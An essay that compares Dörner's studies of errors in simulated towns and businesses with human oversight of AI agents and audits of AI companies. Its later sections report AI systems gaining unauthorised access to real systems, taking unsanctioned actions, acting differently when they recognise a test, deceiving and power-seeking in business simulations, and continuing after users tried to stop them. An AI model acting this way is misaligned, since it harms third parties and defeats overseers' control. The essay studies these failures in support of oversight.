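Dörner and Güss state that their 2022 study doesn't show which errors are more frequent in which situations, or whether managers or students make them more often. They leave both questions to future research. The study gives only one example of each error, drawn from 724 participants, so readers can't tell whether an error was rare or nearly universal.

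The two researchers also made the observations and drew up the categories themselves. If independent observers had classified the same recordings, their agreement would show whether people can tell the 24 errors apart. This check would be especially useful for encapsulation, which overlaps with four of the errors.

### How strong the evidence is for each pattern

The evidence for **ad hoc overcorrection** is strong when feedback is delayed. Hsiao and Richardson conclude that many experiments with different tasks solidly support the same pattern, in which people ignore the delay, correct too aggressively and then have to undo the excess. They found one exception, in a fairly simple task. When Heineken and colleagues had people regulate a temperature over 1,200 steps, control got worse as the delay increased. Telling participants about the delay beforehand did not help, though even those with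 the longest delay eventually learned to control the system. There is less evidence that the corrections are ad hoc. In a fire-fighting experiment, Dörner and Pfeifer found that people exposed to stressful noise made no more errors than others, but more often used the wrong dosage and merely reacted to events.

The evidence for **unchecked side effects** is moderate. In experiments that Hsiao and Richardson review, people did worse as researchers strengthened positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change, as when a larger herd produces more calves. They failed to allow for how such feedback magnifies small errors and side effects, and in one of these experiments they also didn't take correspondingly more time over their decisions. These results show that people misjudge the effects of their measures, but not how often they fail to check those effects afterwards. The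 evidence for that failure, called ballistic action, is still mostly a collection of vivid cases.

Support for **failure to form hypotheses** is also moderate. Researchers have repeatedly found that people who know more about a system tend to control it better, and the successful mayors of Lohhausen asked more searching questions. But people can control some simple systems without being able to explain them, so failing to form a hypothesis matters more in some tasks than in others.

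The support for **thematic vagabonding** is limited. Dörner measured how much the mayors' priorities shifted from session to session, while no one made a comparable measurement for encapsulation. Jansson also included vagabonding among the failures in Moro. But the Lohhausen figures come from comparing good and poor mayors after the fact, and we can't tell from them whether people left a topic because it was difficult.

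**Encapsulation** has the weakest support. The mayor with the ruler and the groups that read for 90 minutes show that it happens, but nobody has counted how many people do it, and no experiment has made it more or less likely.

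## Training and reflection as remedies

Dörner's group also tried to prevent errors by giving the three groups of Lohhausen mayors different training. The blog Isegoria quotes Dörner's account of it. The strategy group learned concepts such as positive feedback and critical variables, along with the benefits of formulating goals and setting priorities. The tactics group learned one decision-making procedure, Zangemeister efficiency analysis, which scores each option against weighted goals. The control group had a vague course in "creative thinking".

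Afterwards, the strategy and tactics groups called their training moderately helpful, while the control group found its course of very little use, but the three groups did not differ in how well they governed. According to Funke, people often overlook that Lohhausen was an experiment, because this result was less striking than the low correlations between intelligence and performance.

The control group had also taken a course and did not praise it, so politeness can't explain the good ratings. Dörner thought the training had given people "verbal intelligence". They had new words for their thinking and their problems, but were no better at dealing with them.

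Teaching overseers a list of errors may not stop them from making those errors. An operator may learn to define thematic vagabonding and still drop the hardest problem whenever progress stalls. An auditor who learns the terms may write a more convincing report without having found anything more. A company also can't judge such a course by asking its staff whether it helped, because the trained mayors in Lohhausen would have said yes even though their training didn't improve their performance.

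However, the experiment was small. If the groups were equal in size, each had 16 mayors, and comparing two groups that small would miss a moderate benefit about 70% of the time. The mayors also learned general principles and procedures instead of a list of errors.

### Ten minutes on 16 errors

Hermida and Güss (2024), in *Some Evidence for the Effectiveness of a Brief Error Management Training*, tested such a list. They chose 16 of the 24 errors Dörner and Güss had described, leaving out those that arise in groups. An experimenter spent about ten minutes reading the two-page list aloud with the trained students and explaining it. One entry warned against thinking only of the here and now, and another against not reflecting because things are going well. The list did not cover thematic vagabonding.

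Error management training usually encourages people to make mistakes while they practise and learn from them, but this version only gave them information. The untrained students saw the list of errors after the simulation, when everyone circled the ones they thought they had made.

In Choco Fine, 76 students ran a chocolate company for 12 simulated months. The trained students ended with an average of $1.27 million and the others with $0.96 million, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. This difference is not significant by the usual standard (p = .08), although it is in a one-sided test.

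The effect was much clearer in WinFire, where 99 students fought fires for ten minutes. The median trained student saved 97% of the area and the median untrained student 84%. The difference was highly significant, with an effect size of r = 0.45.

A general list of advice may work better in WinFire because the problems are visible on the map. A student who remembers to think ahead can see where a fire is going. In Choco Fine, thinking ahead doesn't reveal why the nut chocolate isn't selling. But the two studies differed in many ways, so this is only a guess.

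It is also unclear whether the students did better because they made fewer of the listed errors. In Choco Fine, trained students circled an average of 5.0 errors and untrained students 6.2, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the three kinds of behaviour the researchers measured from the computer logs. The number of errors people circled was not significantly related to their results in either simulation. Trained students may have circled fewer errors because they were less willing to admit to ones they had been warned about.

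In WinFire, trained students changed their commands more often during the first minute, and students who did so tended to save more. Another measure scored how far each student's use of commands was from the average, so using far too few or far too many gave a high score. Trained students averaged 163 and untrained students 33. Hermida and Güss report this as less avoidance of decisions, but by their own definition a high score indicates error. Some trained students may have given commands without much of a plan.

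The list may therefore have worked partly by making people more active. More activity helps in WinFire but could do harm in the cold store, where people are already too active. Unlike the control group in Lohhausen, the untrained students also had no substitute course beforehand, so part of the benefit may have come from the extra attention the trained students received.

### Three questions during a break

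An experimenter can make people stop and think about what they are doing instead of warning them about errors. In *Conscious Versus Unconscious Processing in Dynamic Decision Making Tasks*, Güss, Evans and colleagues (2009) examined a claim that people handle choices with many options better when they don't think about them consciously. Instructions to think consciously led to better results in the more complex of the two simulations they used.

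In the part of *Improving dynamic decision making through training and self-reflection* (Donovan, Güss and Naslund, 2015) that used the Fire simulation, participants acting as firefighters answered three questions: which aspects of the game they understood well, which they did not, and what they would do differently when they went back to it. They did better than both people who were not asked these questions and people who spent a break on an unrelated task. The second comparison is useful because a break might improve performance just by letting people rest.

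The questions also require people to name what they don't understand. A commander who does this may notice that they have never checked how the wind affects the fire, which no general list of errors would mention.

Donovan and colleagues then tried similar questions in Choco Fine with 69 graduate business students and analysed the results of 65. The trained students watched a ten-minute presentation on the steps of decision-making, from identifying goals to checking effects. They also received a handout with questions about what they had done well, what they could do better, and how they could use the steps more effectively. They kept the handout while they ran the company for at least eight simulated months.

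Everyone started with about $2.18 million. Over the eight months, the trained students had an average balance of $1.66 million and the untrained students $1.22 million, a large effect (d = 0.97). The trained students also closed more of the gap between orders and sales of nut chocolate in the first two months. But their average balance was still well below the starting amount, so the training mostly helped them lose less.

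The study's design makes it hard to say how much of this the training caused. Donovan and colleagues trained one section of a business course and used another as the control group. The two sections had the same professor and were similar in age, gender and computer experience, but they may have differed in unmeasured ways. The trained students also received the questions together with the lesson on decision-making, so the effect of the questions can't be separated from that of the lesson.

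A questionnaire about the students' usual habits raises further doubt about reflection as the explanation. Students who described themselves as more reflective lost money more slowly, but they also tended to change their decisions less. The trained students changed theirs much more, altering their advertising in an average of 7.3 months, against 3.6 for the others. If the training had worked mainly by making people reflective, we would expect the trained students to have behaved more like the reflective ones.

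The effect of training did not differ significantly between more and less reflective students, so the analysis doesn't support the claim in the study's abstract that the least reflective students benefited most.

Other evidence also supports reflection. *Systematic metacognitive reflection helps people discover farsighted decision strategies* summarises earlier research in which people who analysed and evaluated their own behaviour performed better afterwards. The paper describes the procedure as working out which actions helped and which did harm, then planning how to improve. This is more demanding than asking people whether they feel they are doing well.

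### Practising on other problems

Dörner also proposed that people could learn to handle complex problems by working through many different ones. Kretzschmar and Süß tested this idea with 110 students in *A study on the training of complex problem solving competence* (2015). About half spent an average of six and a half hours on five simulations, including a publishing house, a power station and a fire service, without teaching or feedback. Then all the students ran a simulated forestry business that was new to them.

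The trained students learned more about the forest, scoring 5.9 out of 11 on a knowledge test against 4.9 for the others (d = 0.55). But they ran the business no better, scoring 58 out of 100 against 57 (d = 0.05), even though they happened to be better at reasoning from the start.

As in Lohhausen, there seems to be a gap between knowing and doing, but this does not prove that knowledge is useless. Students who knew more about the forest generally ran it better, with a correlation of 0.53. If the extra knowledge from training had been equally useful, it should have improved control by about 0.53 × 0.55, or 0.29 standard deviations. A study of this size would fail to detect such an effect more than half the time. Even so, six and a half hours of practice did not visibly improve what the students were ultimately trying to do.

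### What each remedy changes

The studies use different scales, so to compare them we roughly convert each result into the chance that a randomly chosen trained participant does better than a randomly chosen untrained one. If training had no effect, that chance would be 50%.

| Training | Simulation | Trained participant does better |
|---|---|---|
| List of 16 errors (Hermida and Güss) | Choco Fine | 61% |
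| List of 16 errors (Hermida and Güss) | WinFire | 76% |
| Decision steps and three questions (Donovan and colleagues) | Choco Fine | 75% |
| Practice in five other simulations (Kretzschmar and Süß) | Forestry business | 51% |

The WinFire figure is based on the ranks of the participants' scores, while the others are based on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. Only the first two rows allow a comparison of the same training in different tasks. The gap between 61% and 75% in Choco Fine could be due to the questions, the students' business education, or the lack of random assignment.

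The list of errors teaches people what can go wrong before they start, but they still have to remember the right entry at the right moment and decide which of two opposite entries applies. Hermida and Güss concede that warnings against planning too little and planning too much can seem contradictory, like proverbs. Overplanning is easy to recognise in a story about somebody else, but a team in the middle of a long discussion may believe it is being thorough.

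Asking people questions during the task changes what they do, at least for a few minutes. The questions don't depend on people noticing that something is wrong, which is an advantage if Dörner is right that people avoid noticing it. But people can give empty answers, and someone who believes that the insecticide is useless may list it among the things they understand well.

Changing the task itself, so that people need less knowledge and discipline, may be more effective than training or reflection. People regulating a temperature did better with a shorter delay, but not with a warning about the delay. The ParallelPilot dashboard helped developers finish more tasks. Unlike a mayor of Lohhausen, who could not redesign the simulation, an operator can often make such changes, for example by having errors reported daily instead of monthly.

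### Routines for operators and auditors

Some routines are based fairly directly on these trials, and others only on how participants failed. In the table, "tested" means that researchers compared people who had the aid with people who did not. "Inferred" means that the routine would plausibly have prevented errors in the simulations.

| Routine | Main purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Read a short list of errors before starting | Recognise common errors | Tested on students, with a clear benefit only in WinFire |
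| Stop regularly to ask what one understands, what one doesn't and what to change | Notice gaps and failing strategies | Tested in the Fire simulation, and together with other training in Choco Fine |
| Show all open tasks on one screen | Avoid forgetting tasks | Tested on 16 developers, as part of a larger tool |
| Write down the expected effect before a change | Form a hypothesis that can fail | Inferred |
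| Set a date to check the effect | Prevent ballistic action and premature corrections | Inferred |
| Keep a ranked list of open problems | Prevent vagabonding and encapsulation | Inferred |

A note of the expected effect also needs a forecast of what will happen without the change. If the Moro team that sprayed against tsetse flies had written down only the effect it expected, it would have predicted fewer flies, and it would still have misread the steady count.

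Suppose agents may refund up to €50 without approval, and an operator lowers this limit to €40. In the note, the operator might predict that wrongful refunds will fall from 60 a week to 45, but would stay at 60 if the limit were left at €50. The note should also include something that could get worse, such as the time customers wait for approval. Someone who makes 30 small changes a day can't write a note for each one, so it makes sense to write them only for changes that are large or hard to undo.

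The date for the check should depend on how long the effect takes to appear. In this example, two weeks may be enough to count wrongful refunds, but the operator may need three months to see whether customers are leaving. Until the first check, the operator should not lower the limit again unless something serious happens. Having a colleague do the check may help.

A ranked list gives people something to return to when a problem gets difficult or a louder complaint arrives. The Lohhausen strategy group learned about priorities and governed no better, so a lecture on ranking problems is probably not enough. The operator could compare the list with their calendar every Friday. If they spent an hour on the most important problem and three days on the ninth, they should be able to explain why. They also need to revise the ranking when a serious new problem appears, or they may fixate on one problem,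 as the WinFire commander did with one fire.

Researchers could test the inferred routines in Moro by requiring some participants to write a prediction and a date for checking it before each measure, and having others spend the same time describing what they had just done. If the predictions help, the first group should notice a shrinking herd or an unexpected success sooner.

Auditors can use the same routines on their own work. Before opening the refund logs, an auditor could write down how many wrong refunds to expect in a sample of 100 if the operation is sound, and how many would show a serious fault. Auditors can also examine the operator's notes. If none of an operator's predictions fails, the operator may be very good, but it is more likely that the predictions are vague or were written afterwards.

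## From simulated mayor to overseer of AI: does the comparison hold?

Dörner's participants governed towns, tribes and chocolate companies, but never an AI system. Anyone who expects overseers of AI to repeat their errors is arguing by analogy, from four premises:

1. AI operations share the features that made the simulations hard.
2. An overseer stands to an AI operation as the mayor stood to the town.
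3. Overseers are as new to their system as the participants were to theirs.
4. Organisations do not filter out an individual's errors before they cause damage.

If all four premises are true, the same patterns should recur. At least a few cases are certain, and xAI's overnight change to Grok was already one. But the argument is useful only if it shows that the errors will be common enough to plan for, and that requires the premises to be true of the same operation. A bank where experienced staff supervise brand-new agents, for example, may fit the first premise but not the third.

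### Do AI operations have the same features?

An operator who oversees a company's AI agents as they answer customers, issue refunds and order replacements faces all five of the features that Funke lists. Generous refunds reduce complaints, but they also attract false claims and use up the stock of replacements. Customers learn what the agents will accept, so the situation changes even if nobody edits the instructions. The operator sees only some of the conversations and has to satisfy both the customers and the accountants.

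*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) gives two reasons why operators can't remove the uncertainty beforehand. Developers build agents to handle many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list everything the agents might do. Testing long sequences of actions thoroughly also costs more than most companies can afford. An operator, like a mayor, therefore has to learn much of what matters while in charge.

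But a lot of work with AI agents is nothing like governing a town. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's AI models, including those in Claude Code, its coding agent. The median stretch of work in Claude Code, from start to stop, took about 45 seconds. A developer who asks for a small change and runs the program a minute later gets fast, clear feedback. In early January 2026 only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though this threshold had nearly doubled in three months.

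Anthropic also estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But reversible actions can still cause serious harm in combination. Participants in Tanaland could cancel their measures too, and the famine came from the combined effects of those measures over seven years. Anthropic could examine actions on the public interface only one at a time, so its estimate doesn't account for damage that builds up over a sequence of actions.

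Some of these errors can occur in an operation that shares only some of the simulations' features. People overcorrected in the cold store, which had one dial and one thermometer, so people overseeing an AI operation with a single target may do the same if its results arrive late. But vagabonding is possible only when there are several problems to move between.

The first premise is therefore plausible for operations that run for months and doubtful for short jobs. It rests on comparing task descriptions. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by adding delays or conflicting goals to an AI operation and counting the overseers' errors.

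### What the mayor, the operator and the auditor can do

| | Mayor of Lohhausen | Operator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can see | Whatever they think to ask the experimenter | Logs, dashboards and the agents' own reports | What the audited organisation discloses |
| Can change | Taxes, housing, leisure facilities and much else | The agents' instructions and permissions, and whether they run at all | Nothing directly |
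| Can repeat | Nothing | Tests on a copy, but not what has already happened to customers | A recorded case, if the organisation gives access to the model |
| Can get the blame for | The decline of an imaginary town | Real damage, or the cost of stopping the agents needlessly | Missed faults and false alarms |

If Dörner is right that people avoid checks that might make them feel incompetent, auditors would probably be more willing to check than operators, because the failures they find are mostly other people's. They would probably be less willing to check an operation that they had approved a year earlier.

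The operator also starts fewer things than the mayor did. Nobody built houses in Lohhausen unless the mayor ordered it, whereas an operator may spend the day approving what agents propose, or let them proceed without approval.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, but they can switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

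Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions don't show how well people were watching. Users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. In another 17% they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they had enough help to carry on alone. The experienced users may also have differed from the start, since people who distrust a tool are less likely to use it 750 times.

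On the public interface, people were involved in some way in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People still seem to be least involved in the tasks where the most can go wrong, although Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

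People can intervene less often without overseeing less well. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The agent can also ask for help. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and did so more often than people interrupted it. Such questions would have helped a mayor of Lohhausen. But an operator who deals only with what the agents raise is following the repair-service principle, and will miss every fault that the agents haven't noticed.

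The second premise therefore fits operators who write the agents' instructions, as xAI's staff did with Grok, better than operators who mostly approve requests. Those who approve have fewer chances to make too large an adjustment but more chances to act ballistically, because the results of each approved measure may appear only after they have moved on to the next request.

### What an auditor gets to see

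The experimenter in Lohhausen answered the mayor's questions truthfully and had no stake in the answers, whereas an auditor gets information from an organisation that would usually prefer a favourable report.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked under several such arrangements with Anthropic in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing. After the company commented, METR made minor changes that altered no conclusions.

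Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reviewer with only the public version would presumably have judged the monitoring more favourably.

METR had much more access than in October for two documents that it published on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers could check less of METR's reasoning than in October, though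 METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even with access to redacted evidence, METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain.

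A right of veto can influence a report even if nobody uses it, because the auditor may choose safer questions or milder words. Nothing suggests that METR did so, and it disclosed the terms. But an auditor who asks only for documents that the company will readily provide can look just like one who retreats to an easy detail. Outsiders could tell the two apart more easily if auditors published a list of what they had asked for and what they had received. METR partly did this by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

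An auditor's great advantage over the mayor is being able to run a case again, but this also depends on access. A reviewer who has only a written report can't do it.

The second premise only partly fits auditors. Like the mayor, they have to decide what to ask about a system they can't fully see, but they don't run the operation, so they lack the mayor's power to act on the answers.

### How new are overseers to their systems?

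The mayors of Lohhausen governed for at most 16 hours, less time than the average Claude Code user spends with the tool in a week. Anthropic puts that average at 20 hours, based on an analysis of about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

However, the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so by then at least half of them had been using it for no more than about six weeks.

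The kind of experience may matter more than the hours. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the 36 people who oversaw a coding agent each completed six Python tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so participants had a reason to test further.

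Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The six beginners in Python fixed 17% of theirs, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups are small, but the result suggests that skill in the work being overseen helps overseers more than experience with AI agents does.

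Someone who handled refunds for ten years before supervising refund agents is therefore in a different position from a student who has just become mayor. Such experience may become rarer, though. *Looks Fine to Me* cites Bainbridge's older argument that automation turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in. One person the researchers interviewed beforehand said their coding skills were getting rusty because the AI generated everything.

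Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had turned out. Everyone saw these results, so it is unclear whether feedback or practice caused the improvement. Overseers who find out quickly what they missed may not stay novices for long, but those who find out a year later, or never, are much more like the simulated mayors.

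So the third premise is true of only some overseers. A new model can also make an experienced overseer partly a novice again, much as changed conditions did to the advisers in the DAGU simulation.

### Do organisations catch the errors?

The simulated mayor of Lohhausen had no colleagues who might ask about the groundwater or the swimming pool, but most people who oversee AI work in organisations with other staff, automatic checks and rules about who may change what. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for instance, covers monitoring of the company's internal use of AI, reviews of code changes and restricted environments for running agents.

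*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) measured how such filtering worked in a team of a person, a lead agent and several subordinate agents. In its three experiments, the person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. But in 59% to 68% of all corrections, at least two team members had a part in making, noticing or fixing the error. The agents often found faults by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense.

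The human overseer in this team did useful work by catching one error in eight, though that rate would look very poor for someone working alone. The lead agent caught 41% to 48% of the errors but also introduced about half of them. These counts can't include errors that nobody noticed, so they don't show how many got through.

Adding reviewers helps less when an error is hard for everyone to see. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the silent defect in one task 75% of the time and in another only 8%. A second, independent reviewer with the same chances would lower the risk of missing the defect from 25% to about 6% in the first task, but only from 92% to about 85% in the second. Reviewers who rely on the same checks will do worse still, because they tend to miss the same defects.

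An operator searching its own records can miss something and later recover. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

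The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious.

In this case, the outside auditor helped before it wrote anything, because the operator had to collect the evidence again for a new reader. The case also shows why an overseer should ask how transcripts were selected for a search, since a search can't reveal problems in transcripts it left out.

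Other faults lasted longer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog summary, mentions that a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, had an eleven-month gap that the company had not noticed earlier. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. If nobody had checked that the classifier was working, the gap would be a good example of ballistic action. But it could also have resulted from a faulty check.

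These cases come from a company that publishes some of its mistakes, and we can't tell from them how many errors its reviewers stopped. The fourth premise is false as stated, because organisations do catch errors. But there is good evidence for a weaker version, that organisations tend to miss the errors everyone finds hard to see, sometimes for months.

### What the simulations lacked

AI agents pursue goals, and may do so in ways their overseers did not authorise, unlike the tsetse flies in the Moro simulation, which behaved the same whether or not anyone counted them. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

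A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic lists, as one limit of its risk assessment, the possibility that this is more common than the company believes. Evaluation awareness weakens the best remedy for poor hypotheses, which is to predict a result and check it. An overseer may make a sensible prediction, run a fair test and get a result that holds only in tests. They would need to compare that result with records of ordinary work, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

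Speed is another difference. WinFire was hectic, but a commander could watch the flames spread. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents in which agents went wrong, in many of which people had no usable chance to step in. Some agents finished a consequential action faster than anyone could have reacted, and others didn't pause for approval. In other cases, the agent's actions or their effects continued after the user had tried to stop them. The collection includes only failures, so it can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

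Dörner's participants had time to discover a problem and then think about it, but an operator whose agents can send 10,000 emails in a minute has to think about side effects beforehand or accept them. The operator's important decisions therefore come earlier, when setting what the agents are allowed to do.

People in the simulations also had little opportunity to make the mistake of trusting a machine and doing too little themselves. A town would visibly stagnate without the mayor's decisions, while an AI agent carries on without its overseer's input and delivers something that looks finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they had missed a silent defect.

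A visible failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came straight after one where the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true drop may be much smaller.

A threatened sense of competence is hard to accept as the explanation for the missed defects, because the people who missed them felt sure of themselves. Long-standing research on complacency offers a simpler explanation, that people watch a machine less closely after it has worked well. Dörner's theory also allows for overconfidence, but overconfidence and fear need different remedies. Reassurance might help an overseer who is afraid to look, but it would make one who has stopped looking after a run of good results more complacent.

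Activity is also a poor guide to good oversight. The successful mayors of Lohhausen made more decisions than the others. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, people who fixed a silent defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8). They also spent more of that time not typing, and may have been reading or thinking. A manager who judged overseers by how often they intervened could easily reward the wrong people.

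### Analogy and measurement

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on AI oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. The evidence on Dörner's patterns has the same weakness, and it is stronger for some patterns than for others.

Researchers have found by direct measurement that people who oversee agents accept work without finding evidence that could have shown it to be wrong. This is close to Dörner's failure to test hypotheses, with "the code meets the requirements" as the hypothesis. Researchers have also measured that people lose track of several agents at once, but not whether people leave a task because it is difficult. The evidence for the effect of delay on overcorrection comes from experiments with simpler systems, and only single cases such as Grok link overcorrection to AI operations. The same is true of side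 effects that nobody follows up over months. The link between encapsulation and AI operations is still an analogy.

An experiment could test the comparison directly. Half the participants would run Choco Fine, and the other half would supervise an AI agent that runs it and could overrule the agent at any time. Observers who didn't know the purpose of the study would count the five patterns in both groups. If supervisors retreated into details as often as managers did, the second premise would have much better support. If they mostly approved the agent's decisions with little scrutiny, research on complacency would be the better guide to training them.

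### When the agent is the mayor

AI agents already manage microworlds. Andon Labs, a company that tests how agents run businesses, created Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the business for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers. Some suppliers are hostile, and deliveries may arrive late. The published score is a model's average over five runs.

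The first version, which Backlund and Petersson described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), produced failures similar to those Dörner observed. Every model had some runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got caught in long digressions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly believed that its stock had arrived, failed to find it and decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging the daily fee, the model tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. Some of Dörner's participants likewise blamed an enemy instead of giving up a false belief.

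Those models are long out of date, and more recent reports raise a different concern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 misbehaved in the simulation and rationalised its behaviour. The company had earlier reported deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in several Claude models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than those earlier models, but that Fable 5 behaved worse than Opus 4.8.

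Deception isn't one of the five patterns, and an agent can run a business competently while deceiving its suppliers. An overseer who looks only at profit would be like the Moro team that was pleased with its growing herd. The agent's justification makes this worse by giving the overseer a ready explanation. To test that explanation, the overseer has to compare it with what the agent wrote to suppliers and customers.

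Nobody appears to have searched these runs systematically for Dörner's patterns, so the resemblance is another analogy. Finding them would also bear on his theory. If an agent with no need to feel competent still jumped from topic to topic, as in Dörner's "thematic vagabonding", that would show the error can occur without the need, though the need might still contribute to it in people. Models also learn from human writing, so they may have picked up human habits without the motives behind them.

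Overcorrection would be the easiest pattern to look for, because every order leaves a record. If a machine needs 100 cans and 60 are already on the way, the agent should order 40. An agent that orders 100 has ignored the delay, as players of the beer game do. The overseer can make this check too, but only with a list of outstanding deliveries. An overseer who sees only an empty machine may tell the agent to order even more.
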